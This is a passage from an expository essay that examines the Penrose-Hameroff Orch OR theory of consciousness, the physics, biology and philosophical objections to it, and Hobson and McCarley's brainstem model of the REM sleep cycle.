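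A separate objection is that E_G is too small to affect a protein. The random thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature is about a trillion times larger than E_G for the entire event. Hameroff and Penrose answer that E_G only determines how long the superposition lasts, and that ordinary chemistry supplies the energy for whatever the tubulins do next. This is a fair answer within the theory, since E_G is not a force in Penrose's rule.

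### What has changed since the 1990s

In the earliest papers, a tubulin switched by flexing between two shapes. By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose had dropped the flexing, kept only the shift of electrons, and conceded that their earlier illustrations had been misleading. They also began to favour magnetic states, which depend on the spin of electrons or nuclei, over electric ones, because spin can stay isolated from its surroundings for longer. But the tubulin calculation requires the nuclei to move, since gravity can collapse a superposition only if enough mass is displaced. Hameroff and Penrose say that the effect of electron spin on the position of nuclei is "less clear" than that of moving charge, so flipping a spin may not displace enough mass.

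The other large change concerns timing. In the 1990s version of the theory, each collapse took as long as one cycle of a brain rhythm. In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose suggested instead that the rhythms are beats, like the slow throbbing heard when two musical notes are almost in tune. Microtubule vibrations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz would beat 40 times a second. A superposition might then need to last only about 10⁻⁸ seconds.

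This makes the shielding much easier but the collapse much harder, because a faster collapse needs more mass. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that the collapse would involve a billion neurons, or 1% of the brain. Scaling up their earlier figure gives about 5 × 10¹⁶ tubulins, or 5% of the tubulin in those neurons. They had previously assumed 0.1%. The timing also does not fit. The proposal assumes that collapse takes much longer than one cycle of the vibration, but a 10-megahertz vibration takes 10⁻⁷ seconds per cycle, so the collapse would last only a tenth of a cycle.

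Hameroff and Penrose still prefer the A-lattice, an arrangement of tubulin whose spiral paths they consider best for quantum computing. Studies of mouse brains have found mostly a different arrangement, the B-lattice. Hameroff and Penrose reply that these microtubules contain patches of A-lattice and that a small share may be enough.

### How long a superposition could last

The best-known objection to Orch OR is that the brain is too warm and wet for the superpositions it requires. The physicist Max Tegmark put numbers on this. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, considered a kink in a microtubule, meaning a boundary between stretches with opposite electrical polarisation, in a superposition of two places. An ion nearby feels a different force depending on where the kink is, so its motion soon becomes linked to the kink's position, and this is enough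 to destroy the superposition. The time it takes is roughly

τ = d³√(MkT) / (Ngq²s)

Here d is the distance to the ion, M the ion's mass, k Boltzmann's constant, T the temperature, N the number of charges in the kink, g the constant in the law of electric force, q the charge of an electron and s the separation between the two places. Tegmark used about a thousand charges and a separation of at least the width of a microtubule, and obtained 10⁻¹³ seconds. He obtained at most about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing.

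In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński agreed with Tegmark about whole neurons but replied that nobody had proposed superposed kinks. In Orch OR, the superposed states are separated by the width of an atomic nucleus, about ten million times smaller than Tegmark's separation. The researchers also replaced his thousand charges with the electric dipole of a tubulin, because other ions mostly cancel the tubulin's net charge at a distance, and accounted for the surrounding medium weakening electric forces.

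| Calculation | What is in superposition | Separation (metres) | Lifetime (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A kink with about 1,000 charges | More than 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Hagan and colleagues | The dipole of a tubulin | About 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Hagan and colleagues, with actin gel | The same, in a shielded bundle | About 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

Tegmark's figure therefore does not refute Orch OR as Hameroff and Penrose describe it. But without actin gel, the corrected lifetime is still at least 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. Hagan and colleagues closed the gap by assuming that the gel and ordered water keep disturbing ions hundreds of nanometres away. By 2014, Hameroff and Penrose were calling their predictions about the gel "a moot point", because they believed that experiments had found coherence without it. Setting the gel aside left the original 25-millisecond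 version without the only calculation that had made it look possible.

Hagan and colleagues also used the dipole of only one tubulin, while the theory requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins to share a single superposition. Disturbing any one disturbs the whole superposition, so it should be much more fragile than the Hagan team's figure suggests. The team also objected that Tegmark's formula gives shorter lifetimes at lower temperatures, the opposite of what physicists observe. That is a good reason to distrust the formula, but their own version depends on temperature in the same way.

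Other estimates vary widely. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives 10⁻⁹ seconds when the disturbance comes from ions and 10⁻¹⁶ when it comes from dipoles. *Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics* objects that Tegmark ignored the brain's constant supply of energy and cites an experiment in which collective excitations in microtubules lasted 5 nanoseconds. That is tens of thousands of times longer than Tegmark's estimate, but five million times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

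Tegmark also argued more generally that even a perfectly shielded quantum system would have to affect neurons in order to affect thought, and would lose its superposition as soon as it did. Hameroff and Penrose reply that the brain alternates between isolated quantum phases and ordinary phases in which microtubules exchange signals with the rest of the cell. This answers the argument in principle, but it requires the shielding to come and go on a precise schedule, and they have no direct evidence that it does.

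### Objections from biology and chemistry

In 1995 the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland pointed out that people with gout take colchicine, a drug that stops microtubules from assembling, and remain conscious. Penrose and Hameroff replied that colchicine does not pass from the blood into the brain, and that neurons' microtubules are stable anyway. When researchers put colchicine directly into the brains of animals, it caused severe cognitive impairment and apparent loss of consciousness. This result rebuts the gout example but offers little support for Orch OR, because neurons also need microtubules to transport materials, and damage to that system would impair the brain whichever theory of consciousness is correct.

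In 2009 a group of chemists and physicists in Australia, including Laura McKemmish and Jeffrey Reimers, raised a more serious objection. They argued that tubulin changes shape through an irreversible chemical reaction, which uses up an energy-carrying molecule called GTP. A quantum bit, or qubit, must be able to move back and forth between its states, so tubulin could not act as one by changing shape in this way. They added that driving the reaction fast enough in many tubulins would take too much energy and produce too much heat. Hameroff and Penrose accepted this last point but replied that Orch OR does not need the change of shape.

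The same chemists objected that the electrons in a single ring cannot switch between two separate positions, because they are already spread around the whole ring. Hameroff and Penrose agreed, but said their theory had always involved two or more rings acting on each other.

The critics also examined Fröhlich condensation, a predicted state in which many molecules vibrate together, which Hameroff and Penrose had used to explain how coherence survives. They found that the state would be extremely incoherent and that some of its parts would have to be hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227°C). Hameroff and Penrose objected that the critics had modelled a microtubule as a single line of tubulins, and that resonances had appeared in a simulation of the full surface. But a resonance in a simulation does not show that the vibration keeps a superposition intact.

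In *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness*, Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013) objected that the new version of the theory listed electric dipoles, magnetic dipoles and nuclear spins as possible qubits without defining the states of any of them. The forces between the electron clouds come from momentary fluctuations, which are not states that can store information. They added that quantum processes involving the motion of electrons usually lose coherence within 30 trillionths of a second.

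This criticism is stronger than the argument over decoherence times, because nobody can calculate how long a qubit lasts without knowing what it is. The older version of Orch OR specified a qubit, so chemists could test and reject it. Replacing that qubit with several loosely described alternatives protected the theory from that refutation and made it harder to test.

### Do anaesthetics work through microtubules?

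Hameroff and Penrose cite a study of tadpoles as the most definitive experiment on anaesthesia. The researchers used a fluorescent anaesthetic to see where it went, and linked the tadpoles' loss of movement to its binding to microtubules in the brain. This supports the idea that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, at least for that compound.

The most direct test in mammals is by Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*. Epothilone B makes microtubules more stable and can enter the brain. The researchers injected male rats with either 0.75 mg/kg of the drug or the same solution without it. The rats then breathed 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic, until they could no longer turn themselves upright. Rats that had received epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average, a large effect (1.9 standard deviations).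 *Quantum theories of consciousness* reports that a later study broadly replicated the result and extended it with other drugs that act on microtubules.

These experiments make it more likely that microtubules contribute to anaesthesia. Khan and colleagues also cite surgery on cancer patients, in whom chemotherapy with microtubule-stabilising drugs made anaesthetics less effective. But stabilising microtubules may also change how neurons transport receptors and maintain their synapses, which could delay anaesthesia without any quantum effect. Losing the ability to turn upright is also only an indirect sign of unconsciousness.

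There is also strong evidence that anaesthetics act on targets other than microtubules. In 2003 Rachel Jurd and colleagues changed a single amino acid in a mouse GABA receptor, a protein through which neurons inhibit one another. Etomidate, an injected anaesthetic, then had a much weaker effect on the mice. If etomidate worked mainly through microtubules, this mutation should have made little difference. Microtubules could still matter more for inhaled gases such as isoflurane.

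*Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* argues that microtubules are the only candidate target whose interaction with anaesthetics reproduces the Meyer–Overton correlation. Its evidence is a computer model of how anaesthetics change the energy levels of tubulin. *Quantum theories of consciousness* notes that no experiment on microtubules has yet shown this correlation.

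### Electricity and light in tubulin

Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan passed alternating currents through single microtubules. Microtubules are normally good insulators, but the group found that they conducted far better at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 megahertz, and that conduction improved with length. Hameroff and Penrose regard this as clear evidence of quantum coherence at brain temperature. The results suggest that microtubules have unusual electrical properties, but resonance also occurs without quantum coherence, as in a ringing wine glass. Hameroff and Penrose also infer from a resonance at 10 kilohertz that coherence lasts 10⁻⁴ seconds, but that figure is the time one vibration takes and doesn't measure how long a superposition survives.

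Tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, absorbs ultraviolet light and can pass the energy to other tryptophans nearby. *Self-referential processing* reports that this energy travelled 6.6 nanometres through microtubules in solution. Etomidate reduced the distance to 5.6 nanometres (15%) and isoflurane to 5.8 (12%), so anaesthetics do affect how energy moves through tubulin. But even without anaesthetics, the energy travelled less than the length of one tubulin, about 8 nanometres, while Orch OR needs coherence across thousands of neurons. The experiment also does not show that such a small reduction would matter to a living brain.

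In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported signs of superradiance, in which many molecules share their energy and emit light together. Their calculations covered networks of more than 100,000 tryptophans. In their experiments, tubulin emitted a larger share of the light it absorbed when assembled into microtubules, as they had predicted from the calculations. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* describes this as cooperative optical behaviour at about room temperature (25°C).

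The result is good evidence that warmth alone does not prevent collective quantum effects in microtubules. However, a superradiant state loses energy faster than a single molecule, and Orch OR requires a state that lasts. The experiment also used an external source of ultraviolet light, and it is unclear whether anything similar happens in the dark interior of a neuron or influences its firing.

### Xenon and nuclear spin

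Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that hardly reacts with anything. Its isotopes are chemically almost identical, but only some have nuclei with spin, a quantum property that makes them slightly magnetic. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues compared four isotopes in mice by finding the concentration at which half the animals could no longer turn upright. That concentration was roughly 40% higher for the two isotopes with spin than for the two without it.

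If the result holds up, it is the most interesting evidence here for a quantum effect in anaesthesia, because the small differences in mass are unlikely to explain it. But it does not involve microtubules in particular. In 2021 a group including the physicist Christoph Simon proposed that the spin of the xenon nucleus affects a pair of electrons at the NMDA receptor, a protein at synapses. If so, quantum physics would influence anaesthesia through a conventional target of anaesthetics, and no large superposition would be needed.

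### Wiest's defence and the tests still to come

In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025), Michael Wiest, who also took part in the rat study, brings several of these findings together. He argues that anaesthetics act on microtubules, that quantum effects occur in microtubules at room temperature, and that researchers have direct evidence of a large entangled state in the living human brain. He adds that this state correlates with consciousness and with working memory performance.

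The evidence for entanglement comes from magnetic resonance imaging. In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported an unusual signal that followed the heartbeat and depended on whether people were awake. They could not explain it by ordinary imaging effects, and inferred that something in the brain was entangling the nuclei of hydrogen atoms in water. The inference is indirect because it depends on having excluded every ordinary source of the signal. The signal also came from water throughout the tissue, so even if the inference is correct, it does not identify microtubules as the cause.

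Wiest therefore makes a stronger case that microtubules are involved than that a quantum state in them matters to consciousness. A shared quantum state could exist in microtubules even if Penrose were wrong about gravity, so none of this evidence favours his rule for collapse.

The next experiments could at least link anaesthetics to the behaviour of light in microtubules. *Quantum theories of consciousness* proposes measuring energy transfer in microtubules with several anaesthetics at several doses, and publishing the predictions in advance. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes the same kind of test for collective light emission. If each drug weakened the signal in proportion to its power to make animals unconscious, and the signal recovered when the drug was gone, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

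To test gravitational collapse, physicists would first have to detect a superposition in tubulin and count the tubulins involved. They could then check whether doubling that number halved the time to collapse, as Hameroff and Penrose's calculation implies. They would also have to rule out disturbances from the surroundings, because these too would destroy a larger superposition sooner.

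## Whether quantum collapse would explain experience

Suppose that Penrose is right about Gödel's theorem, that gravity makes superpositions collapse, and that experimenters find such collapses in the microtubules of conscious people. Scientists would then know that the brain does something no computer can reproduce, and roughly where. Chalmers argued in 1995 that they would still not know why anyone experiences anything.

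### Penrose's extra ingredient

Chalmers's point does not depend on who is right about Gödel. A non-algorithmic process might explain how mathematicians reach conclusions that no program could. But reaching a conclusion is something a brain does, like recognising a face or steering a hand, and one can still ask why doing it feels like anything.

Chalmers took the same view of quantum mechanics. Some quantum events seem random, and entangled particles stay correlated over any distance. These properties might help explain how people make random choices or how the brain integrates information, but those are functions as well. He suspected that quantum theories owe some of their appeal to what he called a "Law of Minimization of Mystery", in which people baffled by consciousness and quantum physics would like to trace both to a single source. Stephen Hawking made much the same complaint about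 his old collaborator Penrose, according to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017).

The joke is a little unfair to Penrose, who had reasons from physics for thinking quantum mechanics incomplete and a separate argument for connecting it with the mind. But that argument is about mathematical understanding, and it gives no reason to expect a non-computable process to produce experiences such as feeling pain or seeing red.

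In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, Chalmers noted that Penrose had raised a similar difficulty about computers. Penrose found it hard to see why a computation should produce an inner life when all of it could go on "in the dark". Chalmers replied that a quantum process in a microtubule could go on in the dark too. He also separated three questions that he thought Penrose had treated as one, and sorted several thinkers, partly for fun, by their likely answers.

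| | To simulate the brain's physical action | To produce experience | To explain experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Computation | Computation | Computation |
| Searle (perhaps) | Computation | Physics beyond computation | Physics beyond computation |
| Penrose | Physics beyond computation | Physics beyond computation | Physics beyond computation |
| Chalmers | Computation | Computation | Something beyond physics |

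The entry for Penrose in the last column is a guess, because Chalmers found nothing in the book relevant to that question. Chalmers's own answers show that the questions are independent. He thinks running the right program would produce experience, but neither the program nor the physics would explain it.

### A law in place of a reduction

Hameroff and Penrose answered Chalmers in *Conscious events as orchestrated space-time selections*. They started from the idea that qualia, or some medium from which experience comes, are a basic part of reality. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had described the universe as made up of "occasions of experience", and they proposed that quantum collapses are such events. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) later wrote that "proto-conscious" events have always existed, and that evolution produced a mechanism that organises them and connects them to neural activity.

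Chalmers accepted that his earlier criticism did not apply to this proposal. He had thought that Hameroff and Penrose wanted to explain consciousness wholly in terms of quantum activity in microtubules. He now read them as proposing a psychophysical law under which a simple experience occurs when a superposition reaches Penrose's gravitational threshold and collapses. Chalmers's own theory relies on basic laws that connect physical processes with experience, so he could hardly object to the form of the proposal.

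Collapse is also a better candidate than most for such a law. Chalmers agrees that a basic law of nature about complex organisation would be very odd, just as a basic law about telephones would be. If Penrose's physics is right, a law about collapse would avoid this fault, unlike one about gamma oscillations or the thalamus.

Collapses happen everywhere, which complicates any attempt to explain experience by them. In Closer To Truth's *Penrose-Hameroff's Orchestrated Objective Reduction*, Hameroff calls the ordinary ones "undifferentiated" moments, which could mean two things. Perhaps a speck of dust has a very faint experience when its superposition collapses, which would be a form of panpsychism, the view that experience is present throughout nature. Or perhaps the speck has only some precursor of experience, in which case Hameroff and Penrose have to explain how the precursor becomes experience.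 Chalmers thinks this step need not be as hard as the step from physics to experience, because nobody knows enough about such precursors to rule out an easier one. But nobody knows enough about them to use them in an explanation yet, either.

### How Penrose sees the problem

Penrose's review of *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers's 1996 book, shows little of Whitehead's influence. Penrose calls consciousness a physical phenomenon and rejects the argument from zombies. He would rather conclude that a physical being without consciousness must behave differently from one with it. Penrose says that Chalmers's ability to imagine a zombie proves nothing, because Penrose can "imagine" a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem even though mathematicians have proved that none exists.

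The comparison with Fermat's theorem shows that something can be imaginable without being possible. But someone who follows the proof can see that a counterexample would involve a contradiction, and Penrose does not identify a contradiction in the description of a zombie. His new physics might supply one, but only if it described experience itself as well as how things move and change.

Penrose also used one of Chalmers's arguments to conclude, without appealing to Gödel, that a computation cannot do a neuron's job. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do exactly the same job. The person would go on insisting that nothing had changed, and Chalmers concludes that the resulting robot would have the same experiences as the person. Penrose found this persuasive, but he also agreed with Searle about the "Chinese room", in which someone who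 knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand. Penrose could not believe that such a system would experience redness. Both arguments assume that a computation can do a neuron's job, and because their conclusions conflict, he rejected that assumption.

The argument is ingenious, and it works if one accepts both of the conclusions it starts from. Chalmers accepts the one about the robot and rejects the one about the room. Anyone who agrees with him has no contradiction to resolve, so the argument mainly shows how much Penrose's physics depends on his conviction that following rules can't produce experience.

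Penrose and Hameroff draw different lessons from their theory. Hameroff talks openly about the possibility that the soul survives death. Penrose, an atheist, told Nautilus that Hameroff "goes a lot further than I would be prepared to". He described himself as "a very materialistic and physicalist kind of person", then added that he was not sure what "materialistic" means. He has also said that he does not expect the correct physical theory alone to resolve the mystery of the mind.

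Penrose's materialism and the reply to Chalmers are compatible if the word "physical" covers proto-experience. Chalmers allows that one could call such a view an odd sort of materialism, in which physical reality contains more than physics describes. Penrose would then differ from him mainly about which physical events matter. But if Penrose expects the usual kind of theory, which describes only structure and change, Chalmers's original criticism still applies.

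### Which collapse is red?

According to Chalmers, a finished theory of consciousness would let someone derive a precise description of a system's experiences from the physical facts about it and the theory's laws. No theory can do this yet, including his own. Penrose's formula, τ = ħ/E_G, gives only the average time a superposition lasts. Two collapses with the same E_G would take the same time on average, even if one was an experience of red and the other a toothache. *Quantum theories of consciousness* also raises the question of which collapses would correspond to the redness of red, and finds no clear rule for deriving experience from quantum states.

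Hameroff has suggested that the qualities of experience may be embedded in the geometry of space-time at the smallest scale. This would give the qualities a location, but it would not settle which geometry corresponds to the experience of red.

Signals from synapses prepare each collapse, so ordinary processing in the visual cortex would largely determine whether someone sees a vase or two faces. The collapse would only make the result felt. But a law that can attach feeling to whatever neurons have represented could just as easily attach it to Crick and Koch's winning coalition of neurons or to a broadcast across the cortex.

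*Non-separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness* (2022) raises the narrower question of which of the brain's degrees of freedom (the independent ways its parts can vary) take part in a collapse, and how that affects the experience. For example, if a water molecule becomes entangled with a microtubule just before the collapse, it is unclear whether the molecule contributes anything to what the person feels.

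### What non-computability adds

Penrose became interested in collapse through physics, and he connected it with the mind because he thought understanding needs a non-computable process. But computability plays no part in the law that links collapse to experience. The law applies even to a speck of dust, which presumably understands nothing. It could still be true if the surviving alternative were selected purely at random and a computer could simulate the whole process. It is equally conceivable that a non-computable influence selects the alternative without anyone feeling anything.

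Penrose connects quantum collapse to experience through understanding, which he thinks requires awareness. He may be right, but that would show only that anyone who understands is also aware. Most experiences, such as smelling a rose, also do not involve understanding a proof.

Perhaps non-computability allows experience to have effects. On this view, experience would influence the brain at the point where one alternative is selected. Penrose told Nautilus that when a speck of dust in two places settles in one of them, "that's a choice", but that he had no idea whether the speck or the universe makes it.

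Wiest is more confident, and argues that a quantum state of microtubules solves the problem of epiphenomenalism, the worry that experience has no effects. But Chalmers describes a solution, taken from Bertrand Russell, that needs no new physics. Physics describes what a particle does, but not what it is like in itself. Its mass, for example, is its tendency to resist acceleration. If the particle's inner nature is experiential or proto-experiential, then experience is already part of every physical cause. This could be true even if every law of physics were computable.

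### From many events to one experience

Russell's idea faces a well-known difficulty called the combination problem, which also threatens Orch OR. If the basic ingredients of the world have tiny experiences, how do these add up to the experience of a person? Goff traces the problem to a passage in which William James imagines shuffling a hundred feelings and packing them close together. James did not think this would produce a further feeling that included them all. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* (2024) quotes him as writing, "Private minds do not agglomerate into a higher compound mind."

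Chalmers divides the problem into three, which *Quantum panprotopsychism and a consciousness-centered universe* (2025) summarises:

- how many small subjects become one subject;
- how simple qualities produce the great variety that people experience;
- how experiences come to have a complex structure, as when someone sees a red disc to the left of a green one.

In his reply to Hameroff and Penrose, Chalmers asks how billions of microscopic events of experience could produce one complex consciousness. The question does not quite fit the original version of Orch OR, in which a conscious moment is a single collapse across about 20,000 neurons, so there are not many small subjects to combine. Elsewhere in the same paper, Chalmers discusses theories in which consciousness collapses the quantum state, and suggests that their greatest virtue may be that they involve one event instead of innumerable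 small ones. But he also wonders why a single event should have so many different qualities at once.

A single collapse therefore helps explain the unity of the subject more than the quality or structure of experience. Even its explanation of unity is doubtful, because each conscious collapse would involve only about one in five billion of the brain's tubulins. Several could presumably happen in one brain at once, and Hameroff and Penrose would then have to explain why the person has one stream of experience rather than several.

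The collapses also have to form a stream. *Quantum theories of consciousness* asks why 40 collapses a second would not feel like a flicker, but notes that research on perception in brief, separate windows makes this objection less serious. Even so, having one experience after another does not by itself make a person aware of the sequence. To hear a melody, a person needs some trace of the earlier notes in the present moment, and memory could provide that with or without quantum collapse.

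### Does entanglement make experience one?

The boldest claim for quantum theories is that entanglement explains why experience is unified. *Can quantum physics help solve the hard problem of consciousness?* (2018) argues that experience is complex and yet unified, whereas one can always analyse a classical system into its parts without losing anything except convenience. In an entangled system the whole has a definite state and the parts do not. The simplest example is a pair of particles that can each be in state 0 or state 1:

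(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2

The pair is in a superposition of both particles being 0 and both being 1. This describes the pair completely, but neither particle has a definite state of its own. Measuring one particle gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the same measurement on the other always gives the same result as the first.

Larger systems can also be very complex. *Quantum panprotopsychism and the combination problem* points out that the number of independent measurable quantities grows exponentially with the number of particles. Ten two-state particles considered separately have three such quantities each, or 30 in total. Considered together, they have 4¹⁰ − 1, or more than a million. When the particles are entangled, the 30 single-particle quantities do not determine the rest.

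In this physical sense, a whole is more than its parts, and classical physics has no equivalent. But entanglement is too common to explain unity by itself. *Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025), which favours a quantum solution, notes that interactions usually produce entanglement. According to a passage in Qualia Computing's *Binding Quiddities* (2019), the entangled whole is the entire universe on some interpretations of quantum mechanics, which is far too large to be one person's mind. Orch OR has an advantage here, since a collapse could mark off the system that has the experience, but only if the tubulins were entangled with one another and with almost nothing else.

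*Quantum information in neural systems* (2021) argues that quantum coherence, in the technical sense of a system having a definite quantum state of its own, implies separateness rather than binding. A microtubule coherent in this sense would not be entangled with any other microtubule. This does not refute Orch OR, because a large group can have a definite state while its members have none, as the pair of particles does. But it means that finding coherence in single microtubules would not be evidence for a unified mind. The theory needs entanglement between neurons, which even its supporters in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction* say "has yet to be proven".

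The timing is also awkward, because the experience comes with the collapse, and the collapse ends the entanglement that was supposed to unify the experience. Hameroff and Penrose could answer that the collapse is a single event because it selects one alternative for the whole group at once. The unity would then belong to the event, but they would still have to explain how the event contains a red disc on the left and a green one on the right. The two discs look definite and distinct, unlike the parts of an entangled pair.

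It is also unclear whether a unified experience needs a physical state of this kind. Replying to a proposal by the physicist Chris Clarke, Chalmers observed that the physical basis of the mind has to be spread out in space, but that classical physics allows this equally well. He accepted that entanglement might matter if a unified experience requires a unified physical basis. That requirement is an assumption about how experience depends on matter, and it does not follow from quantum mechanics.

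Other theories have no complete answer either. Mendelovici argues in *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone* that materialists and dualists also have to explain how experiences form a unified whole, how they get their structure and how new ranges of qualities arise. She suggests that people do not know some key facts about how mental states combine. Her argument is a good reason not to reject Orch OR merely because it has a combination problem, but it also removes one of the main reasons for preferring Orch OR.

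Neven and colleagues have proposed something closer to a test. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* reports that they think the number of entangled degrees of freedom limits how rich an experience can be, so entangling a brain with a quantum computer might expand a person's experience. The technology is far out of reach. If it existed, a volunteer could at least say whether their experience had changed, but researchers would have to check that the machine had not simply altered the brain's ordinary signals.

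## Hobson's first theory: how the brainstem starts a dream

Penrose and Hameroff proposed one kind of physical event as the basis of every conscious moment. Hobson started from the fact that a person's experience changes greatly over a night, and asked what changes in the brain at the same time. He found his answer in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Crick and Koch compared the brainstem to a television set's electrical supply.

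### The discovery of REM sleep

In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman reported that sleepers' eyes dart under their closed lids at regular intervals through the night. During these periods, called REM (rapid eye movement) sleep, the brain's electrical rhythm looks much as it does in waking. Solms (1999), in *The Interpretation of Dreams and the Neurosciences*, says that REM sleep returns about every 90 minutes and fills about a quarter of the night. In the early studies, people who woke from it reported a dream up to 95% of the time, against 5 to 10% for the rest of sleep, called NREM (non-REM) sleep. Later experiments found far more dreaming in NREM sleep than the early studies had, but for two decades most researchers took REM sleep to be the physical side of dreaming.

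Michel Jouvet found that cats in REM sleep lose nearly all muscle tone while their brain rhythms resemble those of waking cats. He traced this state to the pons, a region of the brainstem, by removing parts of the brain. REM sleep recurred regularly even in cats without cerebral hemispheres. When he damaged a small area of the pons, the paralysis disappeared, and sleeping cats got up and moved as if they were acting out dreams.

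These findings were hard to reconcile with Sigmund Freud's theory that dreams begin with an unconscious wish. In his account, the dream shows the wish as fulfilled, which lets the person stay asleep, but a mental censor disguises the wish first, so the dream seems strange and needs interpretation. McCarley and Hobson (1977), in *The neurobiological origins of psychoanalytic dream theory*, argued that Freud had taken this model of the mind from his own speculations about the brain in 1895, many of which had turned out to be wrong. That alone does not refute him, because a theory can be right even if the ideas that inspired it were wrong. The timing of REM sleep is better evidence against him. If a clock in the pons keeps running without a cortex, a wish is unlikely to start it.

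### Recordings from sleeping cats

Hobson and his Harvard colleague Robert McCarley looked for the clock that times the sleep cycle by recording from single neurons in cats' brainstems as the animals slept and woke. *Evolving concepts of sleep cycle generation* reviews their findings and those of other researchers (Hobson, Lydic and Baghdoyan, 1986).

Neurons in the locus coeruleus, a cluster of cells in the pons that release noradrenaline, fired steadily in waking, slowed in NREM sleep and nearly stopped in REM sleep. Another group found the same pattern in the raphe nuclei, whose cells release serotonin. In *DREAMING and the BRAIN*, Hobson, Pace-Schott and Stickgold (2000) put typical rates at 2 to 4 impulses a second in waking, 1 to 2 in NREM sleep and 0.01 to 0.1 in REM sleep. Hobson called these neurons "REM-off" cells.

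Giant cells elsewhere in the pons did the reverse. Their firing began to rise as much as five minutes before REM sleep, according to Poirier (2012), and peaked during it. Hobson and McCarley supposed that these "REM-on" cells both release and respond to acetylcholine, another chemical messenger. A rise in firing could be an effect of REM sleep instead of its cause, so experiments with drugs were more informative. When researchers injected a substance that mimics acetylcholine into one part of the pons, cats entered a state resembling REM sleep. But by 1986 nobody had shown that any of the recorded REM-on cells released acetylcholine.

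### Predators and prey in the pons

In 1975 McCarley and Hobson proposed that the sleep cycle comes from the interaction of the two populations. In their reciprocal-interaction model, x is the activity of the REM-on cells, y is the activity of the REM-off cells, and a, b, c and d are positive constants:

dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + dxy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which x and y change. Manca (2016), in *An introduction to the mathematical modeling of the sleep*, explains the four terms on the right:

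- ax: REM-on cells excite one another, so their activity grows faster the more active they already are;
- −bxy: REM-off cells inhibit REM-on cells, by an amount that depends on the activity of both;
- −cy: REM-off cells inhibit themselves, so their activity dies away if nothing excites them;
- dxy: REM-on cells excite REM-off cells.

Ecologists use the same equations to describe how populations of predators and prey change. Hares multiply on their own, lynxes eat them, and lynxes starve without hares. REM-on cells correspond to the hares and REM-off cells to the lynxes.

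The equations produce a cycle because each population reacts to the other with a delay.

1. In NREM sleep, REM-on activity is low, so little excites the REM-off cells and their activity fades.
2. When y falls below a/b, self-excitation outweighs inhibition. REM-on activity then grows almost exponentially, and REM sleep begins.
3. When x rises above c/d, the REM-on cells excite the REM-off cells faster than their activity can fade.
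4. When y climbs back above a/b, REM-on activity collapses and REM sleep ends. With little left to excite them, the REM-off cells begin to fade again.

If x is exactly c/d and y is exactly a/b, nothing changes. The length of a cycle near this balance point follows from a short calculation. Let u and v be small departures of x and y from their balanced values. Leaving out terms that multiply u by v, which are tiny, the equations become

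du/dt = −(bc/d)v

dv/dt = (ad/b)u

Combining them gives d²u/dt² = −ac·u, the equation of a gently swinging pendulum. One full swing takes

T = 2π/√(ac)

For a 90-minute cycle, √(ac) must therefore be 2π/90, or about 0.07 per minute. The constants b and d cancel out, so the strength of the connections between the populations affects how active each one is but not how long a small cycle lasts.

McCarley and Hobson fitted the model to their recordings with a = 0.55 and c = 0.27 in the model's time units. If a person's a is also about twice c, a 90-minute cycle needs values of roughly 0.10 and 0.05 per minute. Unopposed REM-on activity would then double every 7 minutes, and unexcited REM-off activity would halve every 14. Neurons respond to one another within milliseconds, and the model does not explain why these rates are so much slower. The formula is also only approximate for real sleep, because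 REM-off cells go from regular firing to near silence, and large swings take longer than small ones.

The 1975 equations have a more serious fault, which mathematicians call neutral stability. Any disturbance, such as a noise in the night, would shift the system to a different cycle, where it would stay. To produce normal sleep, the brain would have to begin every night at almost exactly the same levels of activity. The model also could not explain why REM periods get longer towards morning.

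McCarley and Massaquoi corrected this in 1986 by giving REM-on firing an upper limit and a minimum that inhibition could not suppress, and by adding the influence of the time of day. The revised model returns to its usual cycle after a disturbance. Daan and Beersma (1986), in *Commentary on the mutual interaction model of McCarley and Massaquoi*, replied that the firing limits alone could account for the variation in REM sleep across the night, because they left so much freedom in choosing the constants, and that the time of day needed to matter only at the moment of falling asleep. Because the model is so flexible, its fit to records of human sleep supports it only modestly.

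### The wrong cells in the right pattern

The theory's biology has changed more than its mathematics. Hobson and McCarley had held their cats' heads still during the recordings. When other researchers recorded from cats that could move freely, the giant cells fired as intensely during some waking movements as in REM sleep. Cats also still had REM sleep after a toxin destroyed these cells. By 1986 Hobson and colleagues accepted that the giant cells were neither necessary nor sufficient for starting REM sleep, and replaced the single generator with a network spread through the brainstem. They still thought the cells did more than control movement, because their firing rises minutes before REM sleep, when a cat hardly moves.

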